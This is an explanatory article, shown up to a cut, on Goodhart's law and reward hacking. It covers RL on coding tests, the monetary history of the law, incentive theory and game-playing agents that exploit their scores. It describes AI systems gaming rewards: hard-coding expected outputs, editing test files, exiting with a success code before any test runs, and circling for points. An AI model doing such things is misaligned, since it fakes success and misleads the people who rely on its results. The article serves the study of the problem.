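# Goodhart's law and reward hacking when a measurable task stands in for general capability

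## Measures, proxies and training by reward

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. It matters in artificial intelligence because developers train many systems to raise a score, which usually stands in for something broader that nobody can measure directly. Sometimes a system reaches a high score without achieving what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The problem has become more pressing because companies have changed how they build language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Up to 2023, most progress came from training these models to predict the next word of ever larger bodies of text. Since then, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*,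 companies have trained such models further with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely.

Suppose a company wants a model that writes good software. The company has no formula for good software, so it collects programming problems, attaches a fixed set of tests to each, and rewards the model when its code passes them all.

### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

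The goal is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Technical papers often call it the true reward. In the coding example, the goal is good software. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, which announces a set of test tasks for coding models, lists several parts of that goal: correctness, the quality of the tests that accompany the code, staying within the scope of the request, style, and keeping to the project's own standards. The company's tests check only some aspects of correctness. Passing them is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the same example and two others: user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores as a proxy for competence.

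A proxy must have some connection with the goal, or nobody would choose it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward more precisely, as one that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary starting behavior. Among the programs that the model writes before any training on the tests, those that pass are better software on average. This may not hold for the programs it writes after training has pushed it towards passing.

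Even without such a push, code that passes its tests can fall well short of good software. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, review 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who or what had written them. On average, the automated tests passed 24 percentage points more of the models' work than the maintainers did, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Both figures are adjusted for inconsistent reviewing, since the maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had in fact accepted. A maintainer's verdict is therefore also a proxy, though a much closer one. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke code elsewhere or failed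 to fix the problem.

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, with no feedback, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do with a reviewer's comments. The study also did not compare models before and after training on tests, so while it is evidence of a gap between proxy and goal, it is not evidence that training widens the gap.

The gap can widen only if something selects for the proxy, and optimisation pressure is the strength of that selection. The simplest way to apply it, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* analyses, is to draw *n* answers from a model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. With *n* = 1 there is no pressure. Researchers compare amounts of pressure using the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. If the company keeps drawing programs until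 one passes, the KL divergence is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the chance that a single program passes. A pass rate of one in four gives 1.4 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a pass rate of one in a thousand gives 6.9. For the best of *n* answers with no ties in the scores, the formula is ln(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly. The best of 64 gives about 3.2 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 answers. Developers who want more pressure therefore turn to RL, which changes the model itself instead of selecting from its output.

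Other definitions tie optimisation pressure to a training setting. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) add a bonus for random behaviour to the reward, weighted by α, and define the pressure as e^(−α). When α is large, the pressure is near 0 and the agent acts almost at random. As α shrinks towards 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the bonus's influence on training disappears, leaving only the reward.

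### How a reward changes a model

RL works on a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here the policy is the language model, and each action is the choice of the next token, a word or a piece of one. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy acts. The model makes, say, eight separate attempts at the same programming problem. Some chance enters into every choice of token, so the attempts differ.
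2. The company's software computes the reward. It runs the tests on each program and records 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Say two attempts pass and six fail.
3. The software compares each reward with the average, which is 0.25. The two passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the six failing ones a weight of −0.25.
4. The update adjusts the network so that every token choice in the passing attempts becomes more likely and every token choice in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the weights.

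Then the round repeats with the changed policy. If all eight attempts pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In symbols, the update moves the network's parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

where Rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, b is the average, and π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose at step *t*, given everything before it. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. OpenAI's *Intro to Policy Optimization* derives this family of formulas and shows, in its simplest code, one total reward copied onto every action in the episode. A common refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. In the coding example that changes nothing, because the only reward arrives at the end.

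The tests affect the update only through the score Rᵢ, which doesn't record why a solution passed or failed. For example, a short program in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a model's code against a set of tests and captures the full test report, then returns only 1.0 or 0.0. It discards the report's account of which test failed and how. Code that runs past the three-second limit gets the same 0.0 as code that gives wrong answers. The 1.0 depends only on whether the testing process exits with the success code, so a solution that forced the process to exit with that code before any test had run would also score 1.0. The book presents the program as a teaching skeleton and warns that a real system needs a hardened sandbox. A sandbox would block some of these tricks, but the update would still receive only one number.

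The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a model may produce tens of thousands of tokens before it gets a single signal, such as whether the code passed. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, and much less when the result is nearly certain in advance. At a pass rate of one in a hundred, the average is about 0.08 bits. Because the signal applies to the whole attempt, a passing attempt that contained three wrong turns and a lucky guess has all of its steps reinforced. Over many attempts such accidents tend to average out, since wrong turns are more common in failures. But a trick that reliably produces a pass keeps being reinforced, just as good programming is. Rogero calls it almost a tautology that successful hacking during training strengthens the tendency to hack.

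### Overfitting, reward hacking and failed transfer

When people say that a model has "overfitted to the reward", they can mean at least three things, which call for different remedies.

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means doing well on the training cases and worse on new cases of the same kind. If the company's tests pass only good code, but it trains the model repeatedly on just 200 problems, the model could memorise the 200 solutions. It would then score almost perfectly on those problems and worse on 200 new ones. The measure is sound, but there are too few training cases, so the company should collect more.

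In reward hacking the measure differs from the goal, so adding more problems of the same sort does not help. The model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, or it might edit the file that contains the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a setting where both are possible, to measure how often coding agents do either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also counts a less obvious kind of reward hacking, putting too little effort into qualities that nobody measures, as when a model writes code that passes every test but that no colleague could maintain.

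Scoring the model on new problems in the same way as before can distinguish overfitting from hacking. The memorising model's score falls, while the hacking model's score stays high because the same trick works on new problems with visible tests. The researcher Nathan Lambert makes much the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: in overfitting, the two diverging numbers measure the same task on different data, whereas a model that over-optimises has really improved at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite right. Exposing the trick requires checking the software in a different way. Extra hidden tests for the same problem should catch hard-coded answers, but Gabor and colleagues found that they added very little to detection, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

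Over-optimisation is a closely related term, but it describes the course of training rather than a particular trick. It means pushing the proxy past the point where performance on the goal begins to fall. Early on, the coding model may earn reward by learning to handle awkward inputs and read the problem carefully, so test results and software quality rise together. Once those gains become hard to find, the easiest way to earn more reward may be to suppress error messages or write special cases for the tests. The pass rate then keeps rising while the software gets worse. This decline is common but not certain. In the small simulated worlds that Karwowski and colleagues studied, the true reward typically either rose throughout training or rose and then fell.

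Researchers and practitioners differ on how bad the outcome must be to count as "hacking". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which gave the first formal definition, requires that optimising the proxy lead to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* requires that performance fall below that of the starting behaviour, so a model that occasionally hard-codes an answer but writes better software overall than before training would not qualify. Most people who work with coding models would still call each hard-coded answer a hack. This looser usage is more practical because one can identify a hack by reading a single program, but a count of hacks alone is not enough to tell whether training did more harm than good.

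Failed transfer is a separate problem, in which training on one kind of task doesn't improve performance on other kinds. Suppose the tests are sound, the problems are plentiful, and the model has become better at programming, on new problems as well as old ones. It may still be no better than before at planning a product or judging whether a customer's complaint is fair. The model hasn't gamed the tests, and the lack of transfer is a problem only if the company wanted more than programming ability.

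Some real cases are hard to classify. Rogero counts a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues as an example of reward hacking. In it, models meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays instead picked up on which hospital had taken the scan, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This looks closer to overfitting, because correct diagnosis was the right thing to measure and scans from a wider range of hospitals would have made the shortcut useless.

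### What "general capability" means

Failed transfer is a failure only if someone hoped for more than the trained skill. People often hope for general capability from AI systems, meaning performance across many kinds of task, including tasks the systems were not trained to do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires both breadth and depth of skill, as opposed to specialised performance in narrow domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale of breadth by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, on which the second level is mastery of a closely related set of tasks, such as board games, and the fifth is the whole range of human cognitive work. A model that excels at small programming problems with tests attached would be near the second level, however high its score.

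*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) observes that one can in principle list tasks and measure performance on each, but the list is open-ended, so nobody can measure general capability by testing every task. Researchers can only test a sample, as pollsters do. If a system solves 60 of 100 tasks drawn at random, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and the true rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. However, pollsters can draw at random from a register of voters, and no such register exists for tasks. Researchers instead pick tasks that they can think of and score easily, which favours tasks that come with tests. Adding another thousand programming problems would reduce the error in the estimate of programming skill but provide no information about other skills.

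Evaluators can at least choose carefully which tasks stand in for general capability. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats and comparing the results with those of a broad sample of adults. This gives a profile across the ten faculties, so a system's strength in one does not hide a weakness in another. They name three remaining sources of uncertainty: tasks that are poor or too uniform, tasks that do not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, and randomness in the systems, which can give wildly different results when they repeat the same task. They also find large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

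Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks kept private. A public test can end up in training data by accident, and a system trained on the answers may do well on the test without being able to do much else. The coding company faces a more direct temptation, because it is training its model to raise the same pass rate that it might report as a sign of general capability. If it reported the rate that way, it would be using the pass rate as a proxy for good software, and good programming as a proxy for everything else.

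## Goodhart's observation about money and its spread to other targets, 1975 to 1997

Charles Goodhart went to the Bank of England in 1968 on a two-year secondment from the London School of Economics and stayed for seventeen years. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that when he arrived, he was effectively the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory reasonably well. The Bank therefore asked him to work on whether anyone could predict how much money people want to hold, which economists disagreed about at the time.

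### An equation for money

Economists call this amount the demand for money. It should rise with incomes and prices, because people need bigger balances to make bigger purchases. It should fall when interest rates rise, because cash in a current account earns little or nothing while other assets earn more. If the relation is steady, a central bank can decide how fast it wants money to grow and then use the relation to set the interest rate at which people will hold that much.

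In a Bank paper of 1970, Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, estimated the relation for the United Kingdom. It looked quite stable, both for narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and for broad money (M3, which adds interest-bearing bank deposits). Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a follow-up from 1974, used this form:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + ln P + a₂ ln(1 + r)

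Here M* is the amount of money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on some other asset, so a₂ should be negative. People take time to adjust, so each quarter they close a fixed share of the gap between their actual holdings and M*. For M3 between late 1963 and autumn 1971, that share was 36%, and a 1% rise in real income eventually raised holdings by 0.45%. Hacche could not statistically distinguish this income effect from zero, so the fit was weaker than the word "stable" suggests.

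The Bank's economists nonetheless thought such equations good enough to guide policy. The authorities had limited bank lending directly, almost continuously, since 1939, and the Bank considered the limits harmful and increasingly ineffective. If higher interest rates reliably reduced the demand for money, the Bank could control money through interest rates alone. It used Goodhart's work as one argument for abolishing the limits, and a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished them in September 1971. The reform also ended a cartel in which the clearing banks, the large high-street banks, all paid depositors interest at 2 percentage points below the Bank's lending rate.

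### How banks and borrowers broke it

Under the cartel, the gap between the interest banks charged and the interest they paid had stayed constant throughout the period the data covered. Regression cannot detect the effect of something that never varies, so the equations left the gap out (Goodhart, 2014, *Competition and Credit Control*).

After the reform, clearing banks competed for market share by bidding for large deposits at market rates and issuing certificates of deposit, which are tradable receipts for money lent to a bank for a fixed term. The rest of the private sector held about £420 million of sterling certificates from all banks in autumn 1971 and £1,470 million at the end of 1972. In the old equation, a rise in interest rates reduced the demand for money because it raised what people gave up by holding money. Now part of M3 paid the market rate, so a company with spare cash had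 much less reason to move it elsewhere.

Borrowers responded as well. Banks tied their overdraft rates to slow-moving base rates, while deposit rates followed the market. Suppose a large company can borrow at 10% when a certificate of deposit pays 10.5%. If it borrows £1 million and deposits the money with another bank, it earns £5,000 a year. M3 and bank lending both rise by £1 million, but the company plans no new spending. Officials called this the merry-go-round. When the gap between the rates narrowed without reversing, the effect was similar but milder, because a company with both an overdraft and a deposit would pay its bills from the overdraft and leave the deposit alone.

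To restrain lending, the Bank could require banks to place part of their funds with it as "special deposits". This made the merry-go-round more profitable, because banks left short of funds bid harder for new ones and pushed deposit rates up further relative to lending rates.

From autumn 1971 to early 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%, while companies' holdings of M3 roughly doubled. Hacche found that the M3 equation predicted too little growth in nine quarters out of ten. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen in about one quarter in twenty. The M1 equation made errors that large only twice. Hacche then refitted the M3 equation with data up to the end of 1972 to estimate how much of the gap between the money people hold and the amount they want closes each quarter. The estimate was slightly below zero, which would mean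 that the gap keeps widening. Adding the interest rate on certificates of deposit made the equation sensible again. This supports the explanation, although Hacche did not think it accounted for all of the earlier error.

Goodhart had partly foreseen this. In February 1971 he advised the Bank to watch M1 rather than M3, because M3 would become misleading once banks could compete for deposits, but the paper that went to the Treasury kept only a muted version of his advice. Goodhart writes that he had not foreseen that banks would narrow the gap between their lending and deposit rates.

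By November 1973 the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed that any bank whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set pace should have to place 25% or 30% of the excess with the authorities, interest-free. At 25%, a bank that paid 12% on an extra £100 could lend out only £75 of it and would have to charge 16% just to cover the interest, so most banks would stop bidding for deposits. Colleagues named the scheme the corset. In a memo to the Governors, Goodhart described the aim as better-looking monetary statistics, "a cosmetic job", and predicted that most of the lending that banks turned away would flow through other channels. Growth in M3 did slow rapidly, though Goodhart had expected the scheme to have little effect on the economy.

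### The statement of 1975

Goodhart took this experience to a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In one of his two papers there, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984), he called the attempt to run the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, this paper contains the first reference to Goodhart's law. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a joke and was later a little bemused that his public reputation rested on a footnote.

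Evidence from outside Britain supported the joke. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, describes how central banks adopting monetary targets in the early 1970s each chose the measure of money whose statistical relations had been steadiest. By 1975 many of these relations had failed, and the failures seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. Part of this pattern could arise even if nobody responded to the targets, because whichever of several noisy relations looks steadiest has probably been lucky and will tend to be less steady later. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, include this effect among four mechanisms by which a proxy can fail.

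The British case is also a less clear example of the law than its fame suggests. The Bank had used a relation estimated under lending limits and a cartel to argue for removing the limits, and then the limits and the cartel ended together. It was not steering M3 directly in 1972 and 1973. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, suggests that the simple relation between money and income may have been just a by-product of one set of financial regulations. Canada's measures of money had behaved in much the same way after it abolished a similar cartel in 1967, which fits this explanation. On this reading, the relation would have broken down after the reform even if the Bank had ignored M3. But control itself clearly did damage when the calls for special deposits swelled the merry-go-round.

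Some economists rejected this account, holding that the demand equation was sound but did not apply because the Bank had allowed more money into the economy than people wanted. Hacche objected, with good reason, that an excess of money should have shown up in M1 too, and that companies with unwanted money would hardly have kept borrowing more. M3 may still have been useful for its final purpose, warning of inflation. It surged before inflation did, and inflation went on to peak at over 25%. Goodhart concedes that this strengthened the conviction of nearly all British monetarists that broad money was the measure to watch. Whether money could predict inflation therefore remained in dispute, even though the equation predicting money from income and interest rates had certainly failed.

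### Lucas, Campbell and Kerr

The American economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion from theory in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). He argued that the coefficients in an economic model describe how people behave under current policy, so they change when policy changes. One of his examples was the relation between inflation and unemployment. In past data, unemployment had tended to be lower in years of higher inflation. A government might conclude that it could raise employment by accepting permanently higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

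Lucas therefore supplied an explanation, whereas Goodhart had observed a pattern. Lucas's argument also covers policy changes that involve no target, such as a new tax rule. His remedy was to build models from people's preferences and constraints, which a new policy does not change. Goodhart's law is wider in one respect, because it also applies to the authorities that set the target. *Goodhart's law* points out that they have an incentive to show that they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation to claim success. The corset came close to being an example. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* places Goodhart's law before Lucas's critique, which is correct by date of publication, though Lucas's paper had circulated since 1973.

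Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, proposed as a law that the more officials use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. He gave the example of a programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, that paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to particular test questions, which spoiled the scores as evidence and replaced teaching with something worse.

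Goodhart's law concerns whether a relation still holds, and it has no counterpart to that second harm. The merry-go-round could make M3 useless as a guide while doing little damage to the companies that took part. The software developer Alex Chan makes a similar distinction in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, saying that Goodhart's law is about the value of a measure and Campbell's is about the social pressure and corruption that a measure causes.

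Jeffery Rodamar argued in the magazine *Significance* in 2018 that Campbell deserves priority because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant call Campbell's precedence arguable, while Manheim (2020) says in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently. Most people now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that people corrupt the measures by which others judge them, and Campbell has the better claim to that idea, though the claim about statistical regularities and control is Goodhart's.

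A third American, the management scholar Steven Kerr, published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in the same year as the Sydney conference. Kerr collected cases in which organisations reward one thing but want another. Universities, for instance, hope that professors will teach well, but promote them for research. Kerr partly blamed a fascination with "objective" criteria, since publications are easier to measure than good teaching. No regularity breaks down in this example, because nobody had found that publications predict good teaching. Kerr advised organisations to find out what they actually reward and change it. Goodhart's law gives a reason to be less hopeful, because the new reward will also rest on a measure, and people will respond to that measure too.

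### From a regularity to any measure

For some years the law was still mainly about banking. A popular British reference book from 1990, quoted in McIntyre (2000), explained it by the ease with which financial institutions can devise new types of asset. The best-known version came from outside economics. Keith Hoskin, in a 1996 chapter on the history of accountability, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities, took the idea from Hoskin and phrased it better: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

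Strathern's version is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's. Goodhart described an observed relation between two things, such as money and income. Strathern's applies to any measure that somebody wants to improve, such as hospital waiting times or exam results, even if nobody ever checked what it predicted. Goodhart wrote that regularities *tend* to collapse, whereas Strathern wrote that a measure ceases to be good once it becomes a target. Her version therefore doesn't allow for targets that work tolerably well, or indicate how much pressure a measure can withstand.

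In Strathern's own example, a "good" measure is one that distinguishes between students. British universities grade degrees by class, and a 2.1, or upper second, is the class below a first. Strathern observed that the more people expect every student to get a 2.1, the less a 2.1 distinguishes one student from another. That could happen because examiners became lenient, because students crammed, or because teaching improved and nearly everyone learned the material. In the last case, the measure became worse at ranking students because the university achieved its goal. So when a measure "ceases to be a good measure" in Strathern's sense, that doesn't prove anything has gone wrong.

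Goodhart and Strathern both required someone to act on the measure. Later restatements loosen the idea further by dropping that condition. McIntyre, a mathematician at Cambridge, compares the law to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, arguing that measuring a system usually disturbs it. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. But the Bank had measured M3 for years without disrupting anything, and keeping a score in private is less risky than paying people by it.

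### Paying for the measurable part

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom went beyond these sayings by working out how strongly to reward a measure that captures only part of the goal. They used a mathematical model of an employer and a worker with several tasks. Economists already had one explanation for small bonuses. If results depend partly on luck, a large bonus exposes the worker to risk, and the employer must pay extra to compensate. Holmström and Milgrom found another explanation, which applies even when the measure is accurate. Effort on one task usually takes away from the others, so a bonus for the measurable task also discourages work on the rest.

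They used teaching as an example. Suppose a teacher on a flat salary spends 4 hours a week preparing lessons on exam material and 4 hours preparing discussions that build curiosity, which no exam covers. Each kind of teaching is worth more to pupils when they also get the other, so let the total value be the product of the two numbers of hours. A bonus for exam results makes the teacher work longer overall, but every 2 extra hours on exam material take 1 hour away from discussions.

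| Bonus for exam results | Hours on exam material | Hours on discussions | Value to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Large | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Exam results improve with every increase in the bonus, but pupils do best under the small bonus. If each extra hour on exam material instead takes away a full hour of discussion, the value after a shift of *x* hours is (4 + *x*)(4 − *x*) = 16 − *x*². Then any bonus makes pupils worse off, and a flat salary is best.

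The argument assumes that the teacher does some conscientious work without a bonus. If a teacher on a flat salary would do nothing, a bonus could not draw effort away from discussions, and the school would gain nothing by withholding the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also considered changing the job instead of the pay. If one person handles the tasks that are easy to measure and another handles the rest, the employer can reward the first person strongly without drawing effort away from the second person's work.

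In this example, the exam results still accurately record how well pupils know the exam material, and the harm falls entirely on what the exam leaves out. The coding model fails in the same way when it writes programs that pass every test but that no colleague could maintain. By contrast, the contractors in Texarkana made the scores inaccurate even as a record of the tested skills. Tighter exam security would have stopped the contractors, but it would not help with the neglected discussions.

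### Predicting people who respond

If people's responses are predictable, a designer can allow for them in advance. Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself studied this possibility in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023). In their model, a statistician fits a formula to honest data and then uses it to score people, who learn the formula and change their characteristics, at some cost, to get a better score.

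A lender's formula might add β points to an applicant's score for every £1,000 in savings on the day of the application. Applicants can borrow from relatives to raise the balance, and raising it by *m* thousand pounds takes effort and favours equivalent to *cm*²/2 points. Their net gain, β*m* − *cm*²/2, is greatest at *m* = β/*c*, where the borrowed money adds β²/*c* to the score. With β = 2 and *c* = 4, each applicant borrows £500 and scores 1 point higher without becoming any more likely to repay. If the lender halves β, the false increase falls to a quarter of a point.

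When a formula uses several characteristics that are equally hard to manipulate, the total inflation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a standard machine-learning method, penalises this same sum to stop a formula from fitting accidents in its training data, so it also gives some protection against manipulation. However, smaller weights also make less use of the genuine information in people's savings. Hennessy and Goodhart propose that the statistician instead test each candidate formula on the data as people would alter them if that formula were in use, and choose the one that predicts best. In the lender's case, every applicant gains exactly 1 point, so the lender can keep β at 2 and subtract 1 from every score, and the predictions are as accurate as before. The applicants still waste effort on borrowing, because anyone who stayed honest would now score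 a point too low.

This works because the lender knows what manipulation costs and can calculate how far people will go. The Bank of England lacked this knowledge in 1971. The cartel had fixed the relation between deposit and lending rates for decades, so, as Goodhart notes, nobody had experience of what would happen when that relation changed.

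## Game-playing agents that cheated the score or memorised their levels, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, reports that the agent instead learned to steer into a lagoon and turn in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

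More practice would not have fixed this, because circling earned more than any normal run around the course could. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat as a case of reward shaping, in which designers add rewards along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping is safe when it is "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. A loop then earns nothing overall, because it ends where it began, whereas in CoastRunners the boat could score from the same targets on every lap.

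Such a reward can do harm even when it is much smaller than the final reward. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the end gives a large reward M but commits the agent to a long stretch without reward. A flawed proxy also gives M/20 for each step spent at a useful halfway point. If the stretch without reward lasts 100 steps, finishing earns an average of roughly M/100 per step. Waiting at the halfway point earns five times that, so the agent never finishes.

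Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, training it on many racing games so that it could infer that finishing matters, or adding human feedback. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. All three methods add information about the goal that the score lacks. The boat became a stock example, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of Skalse and colleagues' formal treatment of the problem, opens with it.

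### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) went beyond single examples like the boat and looked for a pattern across four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies, each paired with a true reward, then trained agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward. To vary the optimisation pressure, they mainly changed the size of the network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

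| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
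| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest failure came from replacing journey time with average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and a model of human driving controlled the other cars. For example, if 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join, merging might slow all 20 to 50 miles an hour. If the waiting car stops on the slip road for good, the other 19 can do 60, and the average over all 20 is 57. The proxy improves even though one driver never finishes the journey. Small networks learned to merge, but large ones learned to stop the car.

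The change was abrupt because the larger networks had found a different policy, so the trend among the smaller ones would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their actions differed from those of a trusted smaller network. Each of the several detectors they tested scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

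In most cases the proxy and the true reward were clearly positively correlated, even in the trained agents that did badly, so the researchers had not chosen hopeless proxies. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation across 30 runs of the same policy. This shows whether runs that happen to score higher on the proxy also earn more true reward, but not what would happen if training replaced the policy with another one.

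Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be flawed, so five failures in nine is not a general failure rate. Some of the verdicts also depend on how they defined the true reward. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. That counts as a failure because the true reward was the patient's expected cost, but many doctors would call it good treatment. The count may also miss some failures. When Pan and colleagues varied training time instead of network size, a Riverraid agent whose proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement saw its true reward first rise and then fall.

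### Memorised mazes

From 2018, several groups showed that agents could also fail when the reward was correct. Until then, researchers had usually trained and tested an agent on the same game, so they could not tell whether it had learned to play or had memorised what it had seen in training.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used computer-generated mazes to distinguish agents that had learned a task from agents that had memorised their levels. The agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones from the same generator. On the simplest type of maze, agents with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, reached 2.1 in training every time, whether they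 had learned the task or only memorised their mazes. On new mazes, the best of them averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

They then measured how much an agent could memorise. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half and kept the result fixed for that maze. An object's appearance no longer predicted its reward, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, the convolutional agents averaged 2.0 in training and −0.1 on normal mazes. With 10,000, their training score fell to 1.2, which suggests that the network was running out of capacity. A larger network scored 1.6. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports agents that memorised random rewards perfectly in training but failed on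 the test set.

Researchers already guarded against memorisation by adding randomness to the game during evaluation. Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of button presses and ignores the screen, had shown the need for this by outscoring the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Small disturbances ruin such a sequence. Zhang and colleagues tried the same defence on their own agents, starting them in random places or sometimes making them repeat their last action. Agents that had badly overfitted still scored well on their training mazes, and only new mazes exposed the problem. A neural network chooses each action from its current observation, so it can recover from a disturbance in a maze that it has memorised.

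### How many levels it took

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much variety an agent needs in its training levels. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin, the only reward, at the far right. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. For both a standard three-layer network and a deeper one, the researchers trained every agent for 256 million time steps and varied only the number of different levels it practised on. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

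| Training levels | Three layers, training levels | Three layers, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

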